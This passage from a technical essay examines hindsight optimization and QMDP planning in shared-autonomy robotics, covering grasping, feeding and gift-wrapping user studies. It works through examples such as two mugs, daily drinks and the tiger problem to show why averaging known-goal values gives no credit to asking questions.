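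Javdani and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives the exact known-goal cost when motion has no randomness and the planner predicts a single input from the person at each state. The planner can then handle each grasp separately and compare the results. With random motion, the equality would fail because the robot might do better by heading between two grasps and choosing after it saw where the hand had drifted. The true cost could then be lower than that of either grasp alone.

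Prediction uses a soft minimum over targets, −log Σ exp(−V), because the person could be heading for any of them. Two grasps with a cost of 3 each give a soft minimum of 2.31, while grasps with costs of 3 and 9 give almost exactly 3. Grasps with a much higher cost than the best one therefore hardly affect the prediction.

### What the planner assumes the person will do next

The known-goal cost of an action depends on what the person does afterwards, since both of them move the hand. The 2017 paper gives three ways to handle this:

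| Assumption | What the planner computes |
|---|---|
| Stochastic user: the person keeps giving inputs at random, with the probabilities in the human model | The average cost over possible inputs, as in the standard QMDP rule |
| Deterministic user: the person always gives the most likely input | The cost with one predicted input at each step |
| Robot takes over: the person stops and the robot finishes alone | For simple costs, a formula |

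All the arm experiments used "robot takes over". This option is fast, and errors in the human model affect only the belief about the person's goal, not the planning. If the hand moves at unit speed toward a target at distance d, the per-step costs add up to a known-goal cost of αd²/(2δ) inside the distance δ and α(d − δ/2) outside it.

Assuming that the robot takes over and the person gives no further input has two drawbacks. First, the averaged cost is guaranteed never to exceed the true cost only if the known-goal values are exact. If the robot alone would need ten steps to reach the object, and the person's pushes would halve that time, the assumption overestimates the cost. Second, it assigns no cost to making the person fight the robot.

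### Fifty decisions a second

The robot chooses from a continuous range of velocities, so it cannot score every action. Instead, it calculates the direction in which the average cost over the goals falls fastest and moves that way. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the cost as linear near the current position.

With the costs above, every distant target pulls on the hand with the same strength, and the robot weights each pull by its belief in that goal. Suppose A and B lie ahead of the hand, 45 degrees to either side, each pulling with strength 1. At 50/50, the sideways parts cancel and leave a forward pull of 0.71. At 80/20 in favor of A, the forward pull is still 0.71, with an added pull of 0.42 toward A's side. If the hand were directly between the two objects, the pulls would cancel completely at 50/50 and leave 0.6 toward A at 80/20. In that position, the method behaves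 much like blending, with help that grows in proportion to confidence.

Within distance δ of the target, the pull weakens as the hand gets closer, so the person can adjust the final position. The robot adds its velocity to the person's command. In the 2015 version, only the robot's action moved the hand, and a penalty kept that action close to the command. The two versions give the same result after the first-order approximation.

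The system made a prediction and chose an action 50 times a second, leaving 20 milliseconds for each decision. Javdani reports that general POMDP solvers that handle continuous actions took several seconds to choose each one, too long for a robot that has to feel responsive.

### Reasons for never seeking information

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their planner never acts to gather information and performs badly where it would need to. They argue that shared control doesn't require such actions, because the person gives inputs all the time. If several goals have the same best action, the robot can take it without knowing which goal is right. If the best actions differ, the person's inputs will differ too, and will shift the robot's belief toward the right goal. Javdani and colleagues also cite a study of robot manipulation by Koval and colleagues (2014) in which the approximation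 did about as well as planners that seek information.

Their second reason was that people dislike being used as a source of information. In shared control, seeking information would mean moving the robot's hand to a place where people with different goals would push in very different directions, even if that place were out of the way. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers, and other work suggesting that collaboration suffers when people have to state their goals explicitly. Some goals are also hard to put into words, such as exactly where to set an object down.

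Frustration is a reason to penalize questions. A planner that could weigh this penalty against a question's benefit would ask rarely, and perhaps never during a simple grasp, but the QMDP rule cannot make that comparison. Whether people give enough information without prompting is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

### Grasping

The 2015 study had 10 participants, all with experience in robotics but none with this system. Each picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with blending and once with hindsight optimization. Half used blending first. They controlled the position of the robot's hand with two joysticks. Both methods used the same goal predictor, so the study compared only how they helped.

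Participants finished faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral. That lean toward blending was not statistically significant, though with 10 participants only a large preference would have been. One participant recognized the gain in speed but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

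The recorded inputs suggest why opinions differed. Some participants who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and gave input only to correct it. One never gave input along one axis, because the assistance was already moving toward every object in that direction. Participants who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the robot's motion. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues plotted what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and the participant's input sometimes opposed that too. Asking about the goal would not have settled that disagreement, which was about how to reach the object.

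### Feeding

The second study used a commercially available assistive arm, the Kinova Mico, with a two-way joystick and three control modes. Participants had to place a fork above one of three bites of food on a plate, and the arm then speared the bite and served it. In earlier interviews, people who use such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analyzed data from 22, one of whom missed the blending trials because one of the robot's fingers broke. Each person was to do five trials with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite regardless of what the person wanted.

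With hindsight optimization, participants took 18.5 seconds on average, significantly less than with blending or direct control, and eight of the 22 never switched modes. They also succeeded more often than with direct control (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498, barely significant). Full autonomy was faster than hindsight optimization but no more successful. Blending was not significantly better than direct control on success, time or mode switches.

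With blending, the predictor's confidence was below the cutoff 69% of the time, and the first help came after 29.4 seconds on average. By then, someone using hindsight optimization would usually have finished. People first had to turn the fork to point down, which was the hard part of the task. Every bite needed roughly the same turn, so the robot could do it before the goal was clear. One participant said that with blending "most of the hard work was done by me". Since confidence depended on distance, the 69% is the share of time the fork was too far from every target pose. A different cutoff, or a measure based on the belief, would have given a different figure.

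This time people preferred the faster method, hindsight optimization. They liked it more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control. Direct control ranked above both blending and full autonomy on average, but not significantly. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people will give up some control to avoid tedious mode switches. In the grasping study, the hand had needed little turning, and blending did that turning at the end.

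In the study, when the camera misjudged a bite's position, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. Under the cost formula, the pull near a target acts like a spring centered on the robot's estimate of the bite's position, growing stronger as the person moves the fork away. The planner treats that estimate as certain because its belief covers only which bite the person wants.

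### Gift-wrapping

In the third task, the robot and the person worked side by side. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues) first reported it at a 2016 conference. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes in a row, and the robot stamped each one, but they could not easily work on the same box at once. The robot's cost under each possible human goal was therefore the cost of reaching the lowest-cost box other than the person's. Averaging these costs over the robot's belief about the person's goal moves the robot toward boxes that the person probably isn't about to use.

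Because the robot did not move the person's hand, the predictor could safely take the shortcut of using only the path so far. It adds the length of that path to the length of the best route onward, then compares the total with the length of the best route from the start.

Pellegrinelli and colleagues recruited 28 people and analyzed data from 26, who each did the task once with each of three methods. In the fixed method, the robot stamped the boxes in a random order and ignored the person. In predict-then-act, it waited until it was 50% confident of the person's goal, then chose a different box and did not reconsider.

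| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Average rating out of 7, no collision | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Average rating out of 7, with a collision | 4.4 | 4.9 | none occurred |

A trial counted as having a collision if the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Hindsight optimization produced no collisions because the robot kept adjusting as the person moved. Ratings were lower in trials with a collision, but the method had no significant effect on ratings.

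The two reports give identical average total times but different conclusions about them. In 2016, Pellegrinelli and colleagues found no significant difference between predict-then-act and hindsight optimization, and reported that the fixed method was faster than both. In 2017, Javdani and colleagues found that both the fixed method and predict-then-act were significantly faster than hindsight optimization. The later account fits the averages better, since predict-then-act was only 2 seconds slower than the fixed method and more than 5 seconds faster than hindsight optimization. The comparison also confounds the assistance method with the way motion was planned, because the other methods used CHOMP, a standard motion planner that optimizes the whole path, while hindsight optimization generated its motion step by step.

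Both reports list less idle time among the advantages of hindsight optimization over predict-then-act, but the significant difference they give is with the fixed method. People waited 0.46 seconds on average under hindsight optimization and 1.62 seconds under the fixed method.

### Comparisons the studies left out

No study included a robot that asked a question or moved to learn the person's goal. The results therefore cannot show whether a planner that seeks information would have done better, or whether participants would have found it as frustrating as the researchers expected. In the gift-wrapping study, Pellegrinelli and colleagues assumed that the robot's actions do not affect how the person moves, which rules out gathering information, including by asking a spoken question.

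The feeding study came close to such a test. While the camera located the food, the researchers asked participants which bite they wanted, so they could later check whether participants got it. Except in the full-autonomy trials, participants answered before touching the joystick. The planner never received the answer. Adding a condition in which it did would have shown how much not knowing the goal reduced performance and how people felt about being asked.

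The studies also did not test a robot that acted on the most likely goal from the start, with no confidence threshold. Such a robot would have turned the fork just as early, because the turn was much the same for every bite. The feeding results are strong evidence against withholding help until the goal is clear, but they provide little evidence on whether averaging over goals works better than acting immediately on the most likely one.

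### Planning for a person who resists

Some participants had fought the robot, and the "robot takes over" assumption could not represent this. In his thesis, Javdani replaced it with a short simulation of what the person and the robot would each do next. He started from the model of how people act without help and changed it as little as possible to fit how each person responded to help, including when they opposed the robot. The system refitted the model after every trial.

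He tested this online with 55 people who steered a simulated robot through a grid. The robot moved either left and right or up and down, and switching between the two modes caused an 800-millisecond delay. The assistant could only switch modes, so for the steps beyond those it simulated, the planner assumed the person would finish alone. The average cost per trial was 35.7 without help, 18.8 with the original human model and 18.1 with the new one. The share of steps on which the person and the assistant switched at the same moment, canceling each other out, fell from 5.7% to 3.3%.

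Most of the improvement came from having help at all, and the better model of the person added about 4%. The method still averaged known-goal values over the belief, so the assistant could anticipate resistance but placed no value on gaining information. The simulation also restricts the method to discrete problems or to sampling, which loses some of the speed that made the rule attractive.

### Shared autonomy in 2025 and 2026

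Later work still treats the person's goal as hidden but changes most of the rest of the approach. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) credits hindsight optimization with making it possible to help when confidence about the goal is low, but argues that such planners need simplifying assumptions about the goals and do not learn from interaction data. Its method instead trains the belief and the policy together.

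*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a learned system called ARAS that keeps a Bayesian belief but acts on the most likely goal. In simulation, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with fixed goals and more than 96% of the time when users changed their minds partway through. It beat a hindsight-optimization baseline in every scenario. Compared with manual control, it raised success from 86% to 92.8%. The simulated result is evidence against the averaging rule as a complete system, although a planner that assumes a fixed goal, as Javdani's does, is at a disadvantage when the goal changes. Simulations also can't measure whether people feel in control.

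*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats shared autonomy as a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled possibilities and updates them as evidence arrives. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this method to the alternatives, and the other chose direct control. Participants complained that one alternative "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting with wrong predictions. Some participants in a 2015 study had made the first complaint about hindsight optimization.

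Recent work also still uses distance-based help as a baseline. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) compares a method that adjusts its help from the start of the task with two that adjust it by distance or proximity, in a task where people use a game controller to empty a container. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) studies the loss of control in a setting with only one possible goal, which separates the effect of the robot's movements on the person from the effect of a wrong guess about the goal.

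The largest departure is in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), which still defines the problem as a POMDP with the goal as hidden state but never infers the goal explicitly. It trains a "residual copilot" to choose the robot's contribution from what the robot observes, treating the person's commands as an implicit sign of intent. The designer no longer has to list the goals or write a human model. But the copilot has no explicit belief to inspect, so making it ask when unsure would require another way to measure its uncertainty.

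## Why the average gives a question no credit for its answer

Javdani and colleagues could count on steady evidence, because a person using a joystick gives input all the time. Other people give almost none. Someone who asks for "my mug" and goes back to reading will say which mug they mean if asked, but nothing they do in the meantime will show it. This is the case in the two-mug problem where waiting leaves the assistant's belief unchanged.

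The assistant believes with probability 0.6 that the person wants mug A. The reward is 10 for fetching the right mug, -10 for fetching the wrong one, -1 for asking a question and -0.5 for waiting a turn. An assistant that knew the goal would fetch the right mug at once and get 10. It would get 9 if it asked first and 9.5 if it waited a turn first. The 9 and 9.5 are the known-goal Q-values of asking and waiting, and they are the same for both goals.

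| Action | Q-value if the goal is A | Q-value if the goal is B | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch mug A | 10 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch mug B | −10 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

An action's true value is the expected total reward if the assistant takes that action and then acts as well as its belief about the person's goal allows. Asking is the best choice. Waiting is worth 8.5 because the assistant's best move after the wasted turn is to ask.

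Under the QMDP rule, the assistant waits. The person keeps reading, so the belief stays at 0.6 and the four scores are the same on the next turn. The assistant therefore waits indefinitely. After 20 turns it has lost 10 points, as much as it would have lost by fetching the wrong mug.

The score of 9 for asking is correct, but the score of 9.5 for waiting is 1 too high because the rule assumes that the assistant will know the goal after one more turn without the penalty for asking. If the person did reveal the goal during that turn, 9.5 would be correct and waiting would be the better choice.

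A deadline does not fix this. Suppose the assistant has ten turns. It waits for nine of them, losing 4.5, and on the last turn it fetches mug A for an expected 2. The total is −2.5, which is worse than fetching mug A at the start. Some initial evidence about the goal does not help much either. If p is the probability of A, fetching A is worth 20p − 10. This exceeds the 9 for asking once p is above 0.95, so the assistant should then fetch A, but under the rule it keeps waiting until p is above 0.975.

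### The answer drops out of the calculation

The exact value of asking is −1 plus the best value achievable from the belief that each of the person's possible replies would produce, averaged over the replies. The QMDP score for asking is −1 plus the average known-goal value, which doesn't depend on the replies. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption behind the score "strong, crude".

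This matters even when the assistant asks. Suppose the penalty for waiting is 1.5 instead of 0.5. Waiting now scores 8.5 and asking still scores 9, so the assistant asks, but it would also ask if the person answered by tossing a coin. The next table shows how the true value of asking once and then fetching the mug that looks better changes with how often the reply is correct.

| Chance that the reply is correct | QMDP score | True value of asking once, then fetching |
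|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 |
| 85% | 9 | 6 |
| 70% | 9 | 3 |
| 60% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 9 | 1 |

In the 85% row, the assistant hears "A" with probability 0.57. Its belief in A then rises to 0.89, and fetching A is worth about 7.9. It hears "B" with probability 0.43. Its belief in B then rises to 0.79, and fetching B is worth about 5.8. The probability-weighted average is 7, and asking the question subtracts 1.

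The 60% row has the same true value as the coin-toss row, even though the reply carries some evidence. Hearing "B" only lowers the belief in A from 0.6 to 0.5, so fetching A is at least as good as fetching B whatever the person says. The reply gives the assistant no reason to change what it does, so it is worth nothing. Fetching A immediately is worth 2, so asking a single question is worthwhile only if the reply is correct more than 65% of the time.

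After a coin-toss reply, the belief is still 0.6 and asking still scores 9, so the assistant keeps asking, with a penalty of 1 each time. The person gets useless questions instead of silence, for the same reason as before.

Subtracting an action's score from 10, the value when the goal is known, gives the loss the assistant expects from spending this turn on that action, if everything becomes clear afterwards. The loss is 8 for fetching A, 12 for fetching B, 1 for asking and 0.5 for waiting, and the rule always picks the smallest. The usefulness of the answer doesn't reduce the loss from asking. The rule therefore picks a question when its loss is smaller than that of acting on a guess for one turn and no other way of passing the turn has a smaller loss.

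### Twenty days of the wrong drink

An assistant leaves a hot drink outside someone's office every day for 20 days. The person always wants the same drink, and the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to coffee and 0.4 to tea. Each right drink adds 1 to the assistant's score and each wrong one subtracts 1. The assistant never sees whether the person drank it, so it gets no feedback. It can ask once, which subtracts 1 from its score, and still deliver a drink that day.

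Bringing coffee on the first day has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The rule assumes that the assistant will know the preference from the second day, which adds 19 for the remaining days and gives a score of 19.2. Asking scores −1 + 20 = 19, so the assistant brings coffee instead of asking.

On the second day, the scores are 18.2 for bringing coffee and 18 for asking. The gap stays at 0.2 until the end, so the assistant never asks. Its expected total is 20 × 0.2 = 4, compared with 19 if it had asked on the first day. That 4 is an average over two very different outcomes. Because the person's preference does not change, they get the right drink on all 20 days with probability 0.6 and the wrong drink on all 20 days with probability 0.4.

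The error on any single day is small. Bringing coffee today and asking tomorrow would be worth 0.2 + 18 = 18.2, so the score of 19.2 is 1 too high, because the rule leaves out the penalty of 1 for asking. But the assistant makes the same mistake every day, and by the end it has lost 15.

Guessing for a day loses 0.8 and asking a question loses 1. The rule compares only these two losses and ignores the number of days left, so with 200 days instead of 20 it would still ask only if a question lost less than 0.8. The question is actually worth up to 0.8 for every day on which the answer will be useful, or 16 over 20 days and 160 over 200. Asking is worthwhile even with two days left, when it gives a total reward of 1 instead of 0.4.

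Here a designer can't fix the problem by increasing the penalty for delay, because the assistant isn't delaying. It works steadily, and every day the rule scores its actions as if the assistant will know the person's goal the next day.

### What information is worth

In the drinks example, the 16 points are the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves when the assistant can learn something before choosing its actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, observe that a POMDP does not need to account for this value separately. An exact planner treats asking for directions and walking down a corridor alike, because in general every action both changes the world and reveals something. Walking forward, for example, takes time and may reveal a dead end.

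Arora and colleagues study when planners built from known-state solutions neglect information. They define the expected value of an observation as the average value of the best action after making it, minus the value of the best policy before it. Their first theorem is that this quantity is never negative. A planner can always ignore an observation and do what it would have done anyway, so a free observation cannot make the expected result worse. Its value can be exactly zero, as it was for the 60% reply.

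They then define an informative action by two conditions:

1. If the state were known, the action would never be the best choice, in any state.
2. The only effect of the action is an observation, which changes the belief and leaves the world as it was.

Asking about the mug meets both conditions. The definition is convenient because a designer can check whether an action meets it by inspecting the known-goal solutions, without solving the POMDP.

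Their second theorem concerns problems that contain an informative action whose information is worth at least the action's cost. On such a problem, they argue, every planner in the family falls short of the best possible result by at least the value of the information minus the cost of the action. They include both QMDP and hindsight optimization in that family.

The bound defines the value before the observation as the value of the best policy, which is free to ask. In the two-mug problem that value is 9 and the average value after a truthful reply is 10, so the observation is worth 1. Subtracting the cost of the question leaves a guaranteed shortfall of 0. The bound can't be positive in any problem, because the best policy never does worse than asking now. The theorem gives a useful number only if the value before the observation is instead that of a planner that never asks. In the two-mug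 problem that planner gets 2, so the information is worth 8 and the shortfall is 7.

Arora and colleagues use this more useful reading in their example. A drone starts in the middle square of a three-by-three grid, and a car stands in one of the eight squares around it. Reaching the car earns 100, and any other move carries a penalty of 1. The drone can also climb and look at the whole grid for a penalty of 2. The run ends when the drone returns to the middle or its penalties total more than 5. A drone that knew the car's location would get 99 for a car in a side square and 97 for one in a corner, or 98 on average, so looking first averages 96. They calculate that a drone using hindsight optimization averages 34.125, a loss of 61.875.

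The true loss is probably smaller. Under the stated rules, a drone that circles the outer squares until its budget runs out averages about 71, which is still about 25 points behind a drone that looks first.

The drone moves instead of looking because a first move north scores 96.5 on average over the eight squares, while looking scores 96. Moving scores this well because a wrong start loses little if the drone will know the car's location immediately afterwards. If looking cost 1 instead of 2, it would score 97, and the drone would look first and then fly straight to the car. Looking would still not be the best action for any known location, so that alone cannot explain why the drone doesn't look.

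### The tiger that the rule handles correctly

Arora and colleagues also apply their theorems to the tiger problem, a standard test for POMDP planners. In their version, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that a planner of this family will never listen, because listening is not part of any optimal policy when the tiger's location is known.

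The paper's own table of rewards gives a different result. If the location is known, listening has a Q-value of 99, because the planner loses one point for listening and then gains 100 for opening the right door. The average over the two locations is also 99. Each door has a Q-value of 100 for one location and 0 for the other, for an average of 50. The paper's formula chooses the action with the highest average, so the planner listens. It then knows where the tiger is and opens the right door, for a total of 99, which is the best possible result.

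A planner that averages the Q-values of known-state solutions can choose an action that is not best in any known state. In the robot-hand example, it chose to move straight forward, which was best for neither object. A planner that votes among those solutions can only choose actions that are best in some known state.

The version in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper is harder. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 but indicates the correct side only 85% of the time. Opening either door restarts the problem with the tiger behind a random door. With no time limit, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other.

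The QMDP rule gives exactly the same policy. If q is the probability that a door is safe, opening it has an immediate expected reward of 110q − 100, while listening has −1. The rule assigns the same future value to both actions because it assumes the tiger's location will be known either way. The assistant therefore opens the door when q is above 0.9. One net report on a side gives q = 0.85, which is too low, and two give 0.97. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* describes policies from the QMDP approximation as "inherently sub-optimal", which this example shows is too strong.

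The agreement is partly luck. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, the best policy required a lead of five reports. With a lead of four, q is already 0.92, so the rule has the assistant open the door one report early, with a 7.8% chance of meeting the tiger instead of 4.3%. The threshold of 0.9 comes only from the rewards, so it doesn't account for what another report could add.

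The rule also does not account for information that an action destroys. Suppose the assistant has two steps left and q is 0.97. Opening the door now earns an expected 6.7, but then the tiger moves, so the assistant is back at 50/50 and its best last step is to listen, for a total of 5.7. Listening first and deciding on the last step gives 6.6. Kaelbling and colleagues show that with two steps left it is never better to open a door than to listen, but an assistant following the rule opens the door in this case.

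Even where the rule gives the best policy, the assistant listens because listening avoids opening a door and carries only a small penalty. Suppose it could also stand still for a penalty of 0.5. Standing still would score 0.5 more than listening in every situation, so the assistant would stand still forever.

### Rules that can never ask

Some other ways of combining known-goal solutions do have the limitation that Arora and colleagues describe. Under a voting rule, a question gets zero votes, however small its penalty and however much depends on the answer, because asking is not the best action for any goal. In the two-mug problem, fetching A gets 0.6 of the vote and fetching B gets 0.4, so the assistant fetches A at once, for an expected value of 2. In Arora and colleagues' tiger problem, it opens a door at random, for an expected value of 50.

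An assistant that acts on the most likely goal has the same limitation, since it always takes the best action for some goal. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) adds that such a planner can remain stuck with a poor choice, because it takes no action to gain information and its belief may never change. QMDP improves on this by using the whole belief. It can take actions that gain information, but it does not favor them.

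Predict-then-act methods do not ask either. In the mug example, a method that needs 80% confidence before it helps will never help, because its confidence stays at 60%. Its designer chose that threshold directly, while QMDP's threshold of 0.975 followed from the costs, but in both cases the person sees an assistant that neither helps nor asks.

Imitation learning can hide the problem. When there are too many hidden states to average over during a task, builders sometimes train a policy in advance to copy an expert that knows the hidden state. Arora and colleagues point out that such a policy will not gather information, because the expert never does. In the mug example, the expert fetches A in 60% of the demonstrations and B in the other 40%, in situations that look identical to the learner. A learner that copies the most common action always fetches A, for an expected value of 2. A learner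 that matches the expert's frequencies gets only 0.4. More demonstrations do not help, because the expert never asks a question in any of them.

The result depends on what the learner copies, though. A policy trained to predict the expert's Q-values for every action, including those the expert did not take, will learn each action's average Q-value over the goals that fit its observations, which is the action's QMDP score. Such a policy can ask, and in the two-mug problem it will wait forever.

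### How the failures look in use

The expected loss from one turn of each action is enough to predict what an assistant will do under the QMDP rule.

| Problem | Best guess | Question or look | Waiting | Under the QMDP rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | Waits forever | Asks |
| Two mugs, waiting costs 1.5 | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | Asks | Asks |
| Twenty drinks | 0.8 | 1 | not available | Guesses 20 times | Asks on the first day |
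| Drone and car | 1.5 | 2 | not available | Searches blind | Looks first |
| Tiger, perfect hearing | 50 | 1 | not available | Listens | Listens |

The assistant waits endlessly when a wrong action carries a large penalty and delay carries a small one. To an observer, it seems to have stopped working. In a log, the score for waiting would stay the same from turn to turn, always assuming a good result one step later, while the assistant's belief about the person's goal would not change. The assistant may instead keep asking the same useless question, which happens when asking carries the smallest penalty of any way to pass the turn.

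Repeated guessing occurs when each mistake does little harm and the same uncertainty returns. This failure is harder to notice, because the assistant stays busy and each decision looks reasonable. The sign is an error rate that does not fall with experience. In the drinks example, the deliveries are not even a mix of right and wrong that might prompt suspicion, and the assistant's records contain no evidence of a problem.

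Early commitment occurs when the first steps toward a goal are easy to reverse but add up. Suppose the two mugs are in rooms at opposite ends of a corridor, each five steps from the assistant. A step costs 1, a question costs 1, and taking the wrong mug costs 20 and ends the task. The person gives no sign of which one they want unless asked. If the assistant asks first, the expected cost is 1 + 5 = 6. Under the rule, asking scores 6 and a first step toward A scores 5.8, so the assistant sets off toward A. The step scores better because the rule assumes that if the goal is B, the assistant will turn around immediately and lose only two steps.

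After each step, walking on still scores 0.2 better than asking, until the assistant reaches mug A. There the next action could cost 20, so asking scores better and the assistant asks. With probability 0.4 it then has to walk ten steps back. The expected cost is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10, and each step it took before asking added 0.8. The person sees the assistant walk to one end of the building and only then ask where it should go.

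The same assistant can show all of these failures, because its behavior depends on the penalties for its actions. If a designer sees it wait too long and raises the penalty for waiting, it may start guessing instead. In the two-mug problem, the assistant waits when the penalty is 1.5 for waiting and 9 for asking a question. If the penalty for waiting then rises to 8.5, it fetches mug A.

Arora and colleagues suggest rewarding the planner for gathering information, so that methods that assume a known state can still handle problems where some actions provide information. In the mug example, the designer could add 1 point for each bit of uncertainty that an action is expected to remove. At a belief of 0.6 the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and asking removes all of it, so asking scores 9.97 and beats waiting, which scores 9.5. A question answered by coin toss removes no uncertainty and earns no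 bonus, so this rule, unlike the plain one, scores it below a useful question.

But at a belief of 0.9 the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so asking scores 9.47 and the assistant goes back to waiting, although asking is still the best choice. Tripling the bonus makes it ask at 0.9, but also at 0.96, where fetching mug A is worth 9.2 and asking only 9. The uncertainty in a belief does not measure how much a better decision would earn. To set the bonus correctly, the designer would have to calculate the value of the information, and the averaging was meant to avoid that calculation.

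## Checking whether a task needs questions at all

An assistant can avoid these failures by planning for what it might learn, but that takes far more computation than averaging. Before using this kind of planning, a builder can check whether the task contains anything worth asking about, which depends mostly on how much people show about their goals without being asked.

### How quickly the goal shows

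In the two-mug problem, the person went on reading while the assistant waited. Suppose instead that each turn the assistant waits, the person shows which mug they want with probability q, perhaps by reaching for it. The assistant then waits 1/q turns on average, loses 0.5 on each, and fetches the right mug, so waiting is worth 10 − 0.5/q.

Asking is worth 9, so waiting is better only when q is above 0.5. Waiting is worth 8 at q = 0.25 and 5 at q = 0.1. When q is below 1/16, waiting is worth less than 2, the value of fetching mug A without asking or waiting. The QMDP score for waiting is 9.5 in all these cases, so an assistant following the QMDP rule always waits.

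The same comparison works for other tasks. Let ℓ be the expected loss from one turn of the action that the rule picks, and c the loss from a question that the person answers truthfully. If the assistant never asks, it loses ℓ on each turn until the goal shows, or ℓ/q in total, so it should skip the question when q is above ℓ/c. In the drinks example, a day of guessing loses 0.8 and a question loses 1, so the person would have to comment on the drink on more than 80% of days. If the loss from waiting in the mug problem were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a q of just over 0.1 would be enough, so an assistant that can watch without delaying anyone seldom needs to ask.

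Evidence about a person's goal usually builds up over several turns. To measure how many, a builder can record people doing the task, run the belief update on the recordings and count the turns until the belief is high enough for acting to beat asking. In the mug problem that level is 0.95. If the person's moves are as informative as steps in the row of rooms with K = 1, one move toward mug A raises the belief from 0.6 to 0.92, and a second raises it to 0.99. With K = 0.1, the assistant needs 13 moves in the same direction to reach 0.95. The penalty for waiting that long would be 6.5, compared with 1 for asking a question.

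Recordings of people working alone can lead us to overestimate q, because someone who expects help may stop and wait for it, like the reader who has asked for a mug.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo, and answers that last

Under the QMDP rule, the assistant avoids actions that do lasting damage, and this caution does little harm when q is high. When each wrong step is easy to undo, the assistant acts on its guess. In the corridor with a mug at each end, if the person says "other way" after the first step, the expected loss is only 0.8 and the assistant doesn't need to ask. If the person says nothing until the assistant reaches the end, the expected loss is 4.

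The builder therefore needs to know whether each step is reversible and how many steps people let pass before they object. The builder can also take dangerous actions away from the assistant. Fern and colleagues did this in a kitchen game, where the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but the person had to do all the pouring because it is irreversible.

Whether an answer stays useful depends on what is hidden. The file someone wants now is a poor guide to the next one, but a preference for coffee lasts. A hidden-goal MDP draws a new goal for every episode. If a builder models each delivery as a separate episode, the model leaves out every later delivery where the answer could help, so the builder will conclude that a question with a penalty of 1 isn't worth asking to avoid a loss of 0.8.

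### Help that costs nothing to refuse

For one class of tasks there is a proof that a simple rule does well. Fern and colleagues call these tasks helper action MDPs, and they have three conditions:

1. The person can do the task competently alone and, in each situation, regards certain actions as acceptable for their goal.
2. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant offers help with one action. If that action is acceptable, the person always takes it, and the offer earns 1.
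3. If the action is not acceptable, the person carries on as they would have without the offer, and nobody loses anything.

Opening a door for someone and suggesting a folder both fit this description. An assistant that knew the goal would earn a reward of 1 at every step. Any other assistant's regret, the reward it misses by comparison, is the number of offers the person refuses.

The simple rule discards every goal that the person's behavior has ruled out and keeps the starting probabilities of the rest. It then picks the offer most likely to be acceptable, given the remaining goals. The rule is myopic because it considers only the next offer. Fern and colleagues proved that its expected number of refusals is at most the entropy, in bits, of the starting distribution over goals.

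The proof shows that every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the refused action was acceptable for goals that together hold at least half of that probability, the refusal rules out all of those goals. Otherwise, the action the person took instead was also acceptable only for goals that hold less than half, because the rule had picked the most widely acceptable action, and only goals that fit the person's action survive. A goal that started with probability 1/8 can therefore survive at most three refusals.

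Suppose a person wants one of four folders, A to D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The path to them forks three times. A branches off at the first fork, B at the second, and the third separates C from D. The assistant offers A, then B, then C. Someone who wants A refuses nothing, and people who want B, C or D refuse one, two or three offers. The average number of refusals is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875, which is half the entropy of 1.75 bits. No assistant could do better here, because the two branches at each fork are equally likely given what the assistant knows. Fern and colleagues also describe tasks in which every assistant has an expected regret of at least half the entropy. They leave open whether the best general guarantee is closer to the entropy or to half of it.

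The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With 1,000 folders, an assistant that treats them all as equally likely will be refused at most nine times in any episode, no matter how deep the folders are or what the true probabilities are.

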